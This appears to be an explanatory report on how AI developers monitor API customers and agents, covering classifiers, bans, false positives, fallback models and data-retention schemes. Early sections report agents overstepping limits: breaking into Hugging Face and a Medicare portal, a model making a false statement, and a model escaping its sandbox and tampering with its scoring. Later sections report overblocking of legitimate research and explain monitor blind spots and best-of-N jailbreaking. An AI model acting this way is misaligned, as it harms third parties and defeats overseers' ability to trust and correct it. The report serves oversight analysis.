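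- The research model noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an unrelated cloud account, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic sees the newest model's decision to stop as a possible sign of progress, but cautions that three incidents with different targets aren't a controlled comparison.

A monitor reading Mythos 5's transcript would have seen the same false statement and might have accepted the same explanation. Anthropic lists better checks of network logs among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner. In this case real machines looked like practice machines, whereas a developer with API traffic usually has to worry about the opposite mistake. Anthropic was wrong about where the tool calls went even though it had commissioned the exercises and held the full transcripts, and it knows less about the environment of a customer's agent.

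OpenAI's agents did not make this mistake about Hugging Face, at least in the reasoning that OpenAI published. They named the company, noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and disagreed about whether to continue, and some refused to take part. Those transcripts would have given a monitor much better evidence than Mythos 5's.

#### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, "during internal training and evaluation". Officials said the agent was working on a health research task when it entered the Medicare statistics portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it reached both public and non-public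 files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity because of the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account. The same attack had prompted Anthropic to review its own tests in July.

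In September, OpenAI published six more reports alongside its new disclosure policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that all six cases came from training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, invented data and actions without permission. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, also lists misused credentials and files moved online. OpenAI disclosed four more cases in October and rated two of them critical, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company didn't discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

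Meta has had similar trouble. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of its models internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw at another company.

Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for an assessment of AI companies, lists 24 incidents from public documents, and its compilers believe most of them occurred in real use. Of the 24, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, and 13 of those were about Mythos Preview. This may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others. The compilers also found many of the descriptions too brief to interpret easily.

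### When a misuse classifier also stops overreach

In all the incidents in the table that involved Claude, the models ran without the classifiers that Anthropic puts on its general releases, because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. Anthropic writes that those classifiers would have blocked the behaviour in its three July cases. This is plausible, since they block malware and exploits no matter who asks for them. They can do this without information about P, because Anthropic has banned the content for all ordinary customers.

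The protection therefore covers only overreach that resembles prohibited misuse. Deleting the wrong backups or borrowing a manager's password wouldn't trigger a hacking classifier. When a classifier does trigger, the alert alone doesn't show whether the customer requested the activity or the agent started it. If Northfield's agent began to probe strangers' servers while trying to repair an export, the developer might at first suspect Northfield. The user's messages would help to clear the firm, because the user asked only for the repair.

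Vetted customers with Mythos 5 have less of this protection because the model also runs without cyber safeguards for them. Anthropic is preparing separate safety practices for this group. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, someone other than Anthropic was running the same model, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Can monitoring make up for behaviour that changes with context?

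A model's disposition is its tendency to act in a certain way, such as asking before it uses a password. Developers try to train good dispositions and test for them before release. But there is evidence that these dispositions are fragile, which is the first reason to monitor agents.

OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt. That is reassuring for ChatGPT, but API customers write their own scaffolds and prompts. If these can change the rate by a factor of 100, a developer can learn little from a good result in its own product about how the model will behave in thousands of others. An expert quoted by Scimex makes the same point about the tools, access and time an agent has.

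Anthropic's research gives another reason to doubt tests. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off test computer), attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Yet it could look largely normal on broad safety tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. Anthropic's production models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

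A monitor checks what a model is doing in a customer's scaffold, so it doesn't have to predict how the model will act there. The monitor might catch bad behavior even if the developer can't make the model behave well everywhere.

The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for this view. OpenAI found that its current reasoning monitor would have flagged the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI's investigators had used hindsight to improve the monitor's recall for this kind of behaviour before the test. The agents had also described their actions in unusually plain words.

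Monitoring compensates for a bad disposition only if the failure shows in the text and someone can act in time. The payroll login doesn't meet the first condition. The Hugging Face attack nearly failed to meet the second, though no monitor was at fault. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the resulting outage in July didn't know what it meant. They rebuilt the affected service, the tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

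OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is fast enough for slow attacks, but Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour. Even if an alert had gone out as soon as the package was published, it would still have been available for about half that time if staff had used their full 30 minutes.

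Blocking a tool call before it runs avoids the delay, and Anthropic has built a classifier that does this in its own tests. It checks for attempts to escape the test environment or reach the internet unexpectedly. The developer could block customers' tool calls too, but many customers' agents are supposed to use the internet. Without knowing P, the developer would have to block a lot of permitted calls to stop the ones that aren't permitted.

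The customer is better placed than the developer to act. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advises organisations that run agents to set approval points for risky actions, log what the agents do, watch for unauthorised behaviour and keep a way to halt them. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators of an incident need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Northfield could collect all of this, whereas a developer holds only part of it.

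If the agent harms someone other than the customer, the developer has to warn more than just the customer. After finding the Medicare breach, OpenAI took nearly four weeks to notify the Australian authorities. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it did so through a general email address.

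## What happens after a flag, and how often is the flag wrong?

A flag may delay one answer by a few seconds or lead to a whole company losing access to a model. OpenAI documents these consequences in the most detail. Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals, and it often passes requests flagged on its strongest public models to a weaker model.

### From a delay to a loss of access

OpenAI lists several measures against customers and end users who seem to be breaking its rules. One is blocking individual users, and these blocks currently concern biology and chemistry.

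| Measure | When OpenAI uses it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed streaming | A user may be breaking the rules | That user, while OpenAI runs more checks |
| Error on a request | The extra checks fail, or the organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level | Whoever sent the request |
| Warning email | The organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level | The customer |
| Blocked safety identifier | OpenAI is highly confident that a user broke the rules | One end user |
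| Loss of access to the model | Risky requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days | Everyone who uses the customer's product |

During a delay, OpenAI holds back the whole answer until the request passes the checks. If the request fails, the user gets no text. A block on an identifier is much harsher because OpenAI currently can't lift it, even if it was a mistake.

OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to its most capable models when suspected hacking activity passes certain thresholds. This suspension seems to last seven days, since OpenAI tells customers to contact support if they need access back before the "7-day period" ends. Customers with zero data retention face the same suspensions, and OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests from them, sometimes in the middle of an answer.

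If OpenAI deactivates a whole account, the owner can appeal through a link in the notification email or an OpenAI web form.

### Why customers should tell their users apart

Suppose 300 people at Northfield use its agent, and one of them keeps asking it to break into a competitor's servers. Everyone's requests reach OpenAI through the same API account. If Northfield attaches a safety identifier to each request, OpenAI can suspend only that person, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, OpenAI can't tell that person apart from the other 299 and may suspend the whole firm.

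According to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a customer should make the identifier by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a code that doesn't show the original. For visitors who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session ID. A session ID is weaker evidence, because a visitor who returns later will probably have a new one.

OpenAI can notify the customer when it warns or deactivates a user's identifier, though the notice may not include a reason. The customer then has to find out what the user did. OpenAI also expects the customer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and it can still withdraw the whole organisation's access after repeated violations.

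This works for an honest customer with identifiable users. It does little for an agent that runs overnight on a schedule, because there is no end user to identify. A dishonest customer can also choose which identifiers to send.

### Anthropic's weaker models and bans

When a classifier blocks a request on Anthropic's API, the customer receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as hacking or biology. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how to have the API retry the request on a weaker model, which is called fallback. On Fable 5 and 5.1, blocked hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, but API customers have to turn this on, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

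Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm from a wrong flag, because a programmer whose harmless request looks like hacking still gets an answer. It also limits an attacker to the help that the weaker model can give.

Users need to know when a safeguard affects their requests. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards against helping to develop rival language models were invisible to users. Anthropic reversed this within days, calling it "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. It said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and launch quickly with few false positives.

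Even a visible switch can be easy to miss. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of Fable 5, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also warns and bans customers. It warns API customers based on violations it finds across the entire account, so one product's users can cause a warning for the whole business. If Anthropic puts an organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

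The latest figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* cover the first half of 2026, and an older version of the page covers the same months of 2025.

| | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 35,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | About 1,000 | 42,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | About 3% | About 11% |

These figures don't give a false positive rate for the monitors, because they cover every product and every reason for a ban, including opening an account in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. But they allow a rough estimate of wrongful bans. If every successful appeal in 2026 corrected a mistake, at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If people who didn't appeal were as likely to have been wrongly banned as those who did, the share would be about 11%, or 1.2 million accounts. The true figure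 is probably much closer to 0.4%, because someone with 50 fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal.

The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

### How many flags are right?

Suppose a developer's classifier checks 100 million exchanges, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. That second rate is about the share of live traffic that Anthropic's final weapons classifier refused.

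- There are 1,000 harmful exchanges, and the classifier flags 900 of them.
- There are 99,999,000 harmless exchanges, and it flags about 50,000 of them.

Of about 50,900 flags, only 900 are right, or 1.8%. This share is the classifier's precision. In general,

precision = r·b / [r·b + f·(1 − b)]

where r is the recall, b is the base rate and f is the false positive rate.

The base rate in this example is invented, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful, about 15% of flags would be correct. If 1 in 100,000 were harmful, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 111,000 for at least half of its flags to be correct. In this example, it flags one in 2,000 (0.05%).

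Raising recall barely helps. A classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges would still have a precision of only 2%.

#### Adding a second review

At five minutes each, the developer's staff would need more than 4,200 hours to review all 50,900 flags. Suppose a second monitor screens the flags first, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it keeps 810 of the 900 true flags and about 500 of the 50,000 false ones. Precision rises to 810/1,310, or about 62%. Staff review then takes about 109 hours, but the two together miss 190 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges.

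The assumption that the two monitors make independent errors is probably too optimistic. The first classifier's 50,000 false flags are the harmless exchanges that most resemble harmful ones. They will include security tests, virus research and discussions of malware, which the second monitor is also likely to misclassify. If it wrongly confirms 20% of the 50,000, 10,000 false flags remain and precision falls to 7.5%.

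A second monitor is more useful if it has information the first one lacks, such as the customer's identity or the rest of the agent run. Anthropic already uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and 5.5, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

#### The same calculation for whole conversations

Now suppose the 100 million exchanges form 10 million conversations of ten exchanges each. If the harmful exchanges all fall in the same conversations, 100 conversations are harmful. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested a stateful monitor with a false positive rate of 1.47%. We can use that rate and again assume a recall of 90%, although the monitor caught only 65.8% of attack campaigns at that rate.

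| Monitor | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 900 | 50,000 | 1.8% |
| With a second review, independent errors | 810 | 500 | 62% |
| With a second review that confirms 20% of the false flags | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% |
| Conversation monitor | 90 | 147,000 | 0.06% |
| With a second review, independent errors | 81 | 1,470 | 5% |

Only about one flagged conversation in 1,600 is harmful. With the study's own mix of 100 harmless conversations to each harmful one, about 38% of the conversations flagged by the same monitor would be harmful. A monitor can therefore look useful in a test and be almost unusable on ordinary traffic at the same settings. A developer could choose a stricter threshold, but the monitor would then miss more attacks.

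#### Letting Claude assess its own conversations

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude states whether the conversation may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, then adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

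On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison is only with the stronger classifier, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both missed.

Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 mistaken flags in 10 million conversations. The priority score lets staff start with the worst cases, and they may never need to open the rest.

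It is unclear how independent this second opinion is. A false story that misled the model while it was answering may mislead it again when it assesses the conversation. But self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found, so it can't make all the same mistakes they do.

#### Why repeated flags don't settle the matter

OpenAI's thresholds make it less likely that a customer loses access because of one false flag. But large customers collect more false flags because they send more traffic. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, an account with 10,000 harmless exchanges a week would get five false flags a week on average, so a fair threshold has to take volume into account.

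Google's probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions. At that rate, a security firm that sent 10,000 such questions would receive 670 false flags. An automated system would classify the probe's repeated mistake as persistent abuse by the firm.

### Security researchers, biologists and ordinary programmers

The figures developers publish don't show how many people were wrongly flagged, so the evidence comes mostly from individual complaints and the companies' own corrections.

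#### Taking apart a television

In October 2026, a security researcher known as @log4j used OpenAI's tools to reverse-engineer the software in his own Samsung television. On 23 October, OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse", along with about $500 in credit. Eleven days later, it restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026).

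Others reported such bans too. According to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, the first reports from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, came on 12 October. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and promised a fix. Claude Code users reported no bans, only refusals when they tried to turn finished programs back into readable code.

OpenAI's admission makes this the clearest case of a wrongful flag in 2026. The correction took eleven days, longer than the usual seven-day period, even though the researcher had enough of a following to draw public attention to his case.

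Anthropic had received similar complaints in June, the day after it launched Fable 5. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's security team, who found that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post".

#### Blocks that Anthropic chose to accept

Many of the blocks on Fable 5 came from the deliberate safety margin in its hacking classifiers, not from technical errors. Anthropic argues that the margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may unlock only material within the margin, not the dangerous material beyond it.

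When a classifier follows its policy correctly but blocks someone who had done nothing wrong, whether the flag counts as an error depends on whether it is judged against the policy or against what the person did.

Biologists have the same problem, because Anthropic knowingly accepted many false positives in biology so that it could release Fable 5 for other work sooner. In one of Anthropic's own examples, scientists developed captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks work on toxins could block research like this too. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life scientists, but it still advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research.

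Anthropic charges for requests that it refuses on biology grounds before producing any output, because it measures few false positives there. It doesn't charge for such refusals on hacking grounds, which suggests that it thinks it makes more mistakes there. The low figure for biology probably doesn't count legitimate virus researchers, since Anthropic means to block them, so they may have to pay for requests it refuses.

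#### An export tool

Someone can also receive a warning without doing security work. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer posting as sergeykomlev says he used Codex to write a tool that let users and administrators of his company's software export account records. About a day after he finished, OpenAI sent him a warning for cyber abuse. His appeal failed, and OpenAI didn't tell him which request had caused the warning or what to avoid in future. Someone later replied in the thread to thank him for suggesting clearer reasons, but gave no timeline.

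We have only his side of the story, but it is plausible, because software that copies account records in bulk looks much the same whether the purpose is migration or theft. The lack of an explanation is a problem even if the warning was justified, since an honest developer can't correct behaviour that nobody has identified. OpenAI has some reason for caution, because a detailed explanation would also help an attacker learn what triggers the classifier.

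#### Fewer blocks on newer models

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% for hacking and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the eliminated blocks were false positives, and more than half of the blocks on Fable 5.1 had been unnecessary. The tests covered Anthropic's own apps, so the improvement could be larger or smaller for API customers' agents.

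### Stopping an agent halfway through a job

Suppose Northfield's agent is moving the firm's backups to a new disk. It copies the files, deletes the originals, and then has to set the backup program to use the new disk. If the developer blocks the delete command before it runs, Northfield has two copies of everything and loses only some time. If the developer stops the agent just after the deletion, the backup program still points to the old folder, and the next backup may fail.

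OpenAI's monitor for agents that may have misread their instructions can cause the second kind of interruption. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, it reviews the model's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working, looking for risky data transfers, access to sensitive data and destructive changes. An action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't reverse it. Even an alert that reports a successful block doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped.

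Whether OpenAI can stop the agent at all depends on how the customer sends its requests:

| How the customer connects | What the monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with preserved reasoning, a continuous connection or OpenAI's own compaction | Raise an alert and block the rest of the conversation |
| Responses API, with none of these | Raise an alert, if the customer has set up a way to receive it |
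| Chat Completions API | Nothing, although other safety checks still apply |

In the second case, OpenAI can judge a suspicious request but cannot reliably tell whether the next one belongs to the same conversation. The same session-linking problem limited Anthropic's study of tool calls.

A false alarm is more disruptive on the API than in OpenAI's own products. In ChatGPT, a user can sometimes review the findings and let the agent continue, but OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that nobody can resume a conversation stopped on the API. OpenAI tells customers to stop carrying out the agent's actions, keep the records, and have a person compare what the agent did with what they wanted.

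Anthropic's fallback can keep the job going by switching to a weaker model. But the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a web page or an old log file can trigger a switch even if the user's request was innocent. When a block interrupts a streamed answer, the weaker model continues from the text written so far, but doesn't receive any tool calls the first model had written. Anthropic tells customers to drop the unfinished calls to their own tools from the history. If Northfield's scaffold had already started to run one, the weaker model would have no record of it and might repeat it.

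The API then tries to keep the conversation on the weaker model for about an hour. This avoids another refusal at every step, but a job that needed the stronger model may fail later for a reason unrelated to the flag.

The customer can prepare for these interruptions better than the developer can. Northfield could have its agent change the settings and test a new backup before deleting the originals, and require a person's approval for the deletion. If the agent were blocked at any point before the deletion, the firm would still have a working copy.

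### What a ban can't reach

A block stops one account, identifier or conversation from getting more answers from one developer. It doesn't remove anything the customer already has. A script that Claude wrote before a ban still runs, and stolen passwords still work until their owners change them.

A ban also doesn't keep a determined person out for long. The operator banned in May 2026 returned within days. Better identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but they also add work for the innocent customers who send most of the traffic.

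A customer can also move its agent to a model on its own computer or to another developer's model, as the chikungunya platform did for requests that Claude would refuse. Wrong flags can push honest users to do the same. Some researchers who examine what their devices send to manufacturers are now moving to open models that they run themselves. When they leave, the developer loses some of the examples of harmless security work that it needs to teach its classifiers to tell researchers from thieves.

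## Must customers' data be kept for monitoring to work?

Banks, hospitals and law firms often want to use an AI model on documents they can't let outsiders read. Many buy zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer doesn't store prompts and responses after answering a request. But Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that no system can detect behaviour over time without some record of the past. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to resolve this conflict by letting software read stored text that their staff can't.

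### How much has to be kept

The record doesn't have to be the full text. The three suspicious requests about Northfield came from accounts A, C and D, with scores of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.50. The developer's options for responding to D's request depend on what it kept from the first two.

| Kept from A and C | What the developer can do when D's request arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Judge D's request alone; its score of 0.50 is below the 0.70 that triggers a review |
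| Scores | See that A and C sent mildly suspicious requests, but not that they concern the same firm as D's |
| Scores and embeddings | Put the three requests in one cluster, where the two highest scores add up to 0.95, but not read the earlier two |
| Scores, embeddings and text | Have a language model read all three requests together |

If the developer kept only scores and embeddings, it would have to decide whether to allow D's request without knowing what A and C had asked for. A bank might object to stored embeddings too, since they record roughly what its documents were about.

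Under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic already keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. It can therefore count how often an account triggers a classifier, even after the text is gone.

Counting how often a classifier flags each account could catch one kind of attack that Anthropic cites as a reason to keep text. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until the model answers one. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. But if the classifier flags most of the failed attempts, the number of flags would expose the account. Attacks divided into innocent-looking parts are a better reason to keep text, because the parts may not trigger any flags.

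### How the rules changed in 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied even to organisations with ZDR agreements, but not to their use of less capable models. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and each access was recorded in a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required it to be kept.

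Anthropic's help article doesn't explain why the company chose 30 days. That period would have covered most of the month-long hacking campaign that used stolen API keys, but less than half of the May-to-July campaign to copy Claude, which Anthropic ties to Alibaba.

Many customers found the rule difficult. Anthropic reports that when they add another company that holds sensitive data, they have to notify their own customers and change contracts. Other rules may also restrict who can see a client's legal papers or a drug company's safety reports, so one of the customer's own staff needs to check any flag.

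A company that handles sensitive data doesn't always need ZDR. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a separate arrangement for US health data, which allows storage with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and doesn't require ZDR. Customers with ZDR could also turn on retention for a single workspace (a separate area of their account) and keep ZDR for everything else. This helped if a bank wanted Fable 5 to write ordinary software, but didn't help if the bank wanted it to read client files.

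In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI didn't follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to find patterns across requests while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, said the system should catch, for example, someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

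Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. OpenAI's preview may have added pressure, but Anthropic had probably begun work before then, since it developed the system with more than 100 customers.

Eligible customers received ordinary ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. The public beta began in late November, and Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. For nearly three months, Anthropic could therefore check these customers' requests only one at a time, even though it had just called retention essential for these models. It may have judged that established companies posed little risk. That would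 be reasonable, but it means retention was less essential for some customers than the risk report suggested.

### Where the text goes

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a conversation on Anthropic's own API passes through these steps:

1. Claude answers the customer's request. The usual classifiers check the exchange and can block it.
2. Anthropic transfers a copy of the exchange to cloud storage that the customer controls, such as Amazon S3, and keeps no copy itself. The customer can encrypt this copy with its own key.
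3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the stored exchanges and looks for signs of serious misuse.
4. If it finds a pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses.
5. The customer's security team collects the report, looks up the conversations in its own storage and decides what to do.

Neither Anthropic's nor a cloud company's staff can review the conversations, according to Pogorelec. Customers turn on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately, so a company could presumably use its own storage and still let Anthropic's reviewers check flagged text.

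Private Safety Processing works in a similar way, but OpenAI also receives a signal. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. The text can be in either of two places:

- **ZDR with Private Safety Processing:** the customer must set up its own storage.
- **Private Retention:** OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires one. In its August preview, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys for text it stores.

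Customers can choose Private Retention, but OpenAI also reserves the right to move specific customers from ZDR to Private Retention on particular models, with written notice. Its policy allows it to retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review. OpenAI can therefore require storage similar to that under Anthropic's June rule, though without routine human review of flagged text.

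#### What the customer's key protects

Encryption keeps out people who don't have the key, but monitoring software has to decrypt the text to read it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains the general method, in which the customer creates a key in its own cloud account and lets Anthropic use it, and the cloud company logs each use.

The customer can therefore see when Anthropic's systems used the key and can withdraw it. The log doesn't show what the software did with the decrypted text, so the customer has to trust Anthropic not to copy it. OpenAI's customers have to trust OpenAI in a similar way. OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but it didn't explain in its August announcement how the software uses them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted at the time that the technical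 details weren't public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September, and its documentation now cites one.

### When a cloud company does the monitoring

Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and similar-sounding services can send the text to different companies.

| Service | Who handles the customer's data |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
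| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Google |

On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the 30-day rule requires the cloud company to keep the text, and the text stays in that company's systems. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic supplies the model while the cloud company runs the safeguards, including the monitor, and the data never leaves the cloud company's environment.

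This suits a bank that already stores its records with Amazon, because it doesn't need to trust another company with them. But it makes misuse harder to trace. If a thief uses one stolen account on Anthropic's API and another on Bedrock, Anthropic and Amazon each have part of the evidence, and they can combine it only by sharing information. Anthropic already shares technical indicators, such as suspicious network addresses, with cloud companies.

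Anthropic may soon have even less direct access to some customers' traffic. On 1 December, Amazon Web Services announced that it will run Claude inside customers' data centres, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises*. Any monitoring there would need software on site or a connection that sends data out.

### What the developer can still infer and do

The table compares Anthropic's June rule, ordinary ZDR and the two new systems. It covers a customer who uses the developer's own API and has turned on all the privacy options.

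| | 30-day logs | ZDR with single-request checks | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is kept | With the developer | The developer doesn't keep it, with a few exceptions | In the customer's storage, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's storage |
| What software can read | Each new request, and 30 days of earlier ones | Each new request | Each new request, and related earlier ones | Each new request, and a rolling window of earlier ones |
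| Who can read flagged text | The developer's approved reviewers, and the customer | The customer, if it keeps its own logs; the developer only in exceptional cases | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer can infer | What a user seemed to be doing, and which accounts did related things | Whether single requests looked harmful, and how often | The type and severity of a suspected pattern | Whether single requests looked harmful; its announcement mentions no further signal |
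| What the developer can do | Investigate, link accounts, warn and ban | Block requests and act on repeated flags | Block requests, and restrict an account because of a pattern | Block requests, and leave patterns to the customer |

According to Gogia, the 30-day rule and OpenAI's system differ in who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the evidence and the vendor to have the alert. Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI did with its new system, because it sends the alert to the customer and hasn't said it will keep a copy.

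The new system also limits what Anthropic can observe about customers' tools. Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs the agent and records its actions, isn't available under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's hosted code execution isn't covered by any zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement because it keeps container data for up to 30 days, so customers who want to stay within ZDR have to run the code themselves. Anthropic then can't check whether the results are true, and its staff can't read them later.

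### If the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending flags to the customer works best when the customer is a victim. Suppose a thief steals one of Northfield's API keys and uses it to attack other firms. Once it receives the flag, Northfield can cancel the key, check which of its programs used it and look for other stolen credentials. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

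An employee who misuses the agent is a harder case. Northfield's security team can investigate a colleague in the warehouse, but a culprit on the security team may be the first to see the flag. Large banks usually have separate departments that check one another, but a company of 20 people may have one person who manages the account, reads the alerts and deletes old files.

If Northfield is planning a break-in, the flag warns the people behind it. Anthropic can still block any single request that its classifiers recognise as harmful, but those checks miss a break-in divided into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic's announcement describes no next step if the customer ignores the flag. A dishonest customer might also delete the stored records. Anthropic calls the data it transfers "Sealed Safety Data", which suggests some protection against tampering, but a seal wouldn't prevent deletion.

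OpenAI has more ways to respond. It receives the category and severity of each alert, so it can suspend a customer that keeps triggering serious ones. It can also place a customer under what it calls Safety Retention when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. OpenAI's staff may then keep and read text that classifiers have flagged. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives a guilty customer time to stop or move to another model. The misuse of OpenAI's service may therefore end before OpenAI gets the evidence it wanted.

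Anthropic may have a similar power. Its documentation says it may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with ZDR" (zero data retention) arrangements. This is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account, in which Anthropic keeps no copy after transferring the text to the customer. If the exception applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic could investigate a dishonest customer, but honest customers would have a weaker guarantee than the announcement implies.

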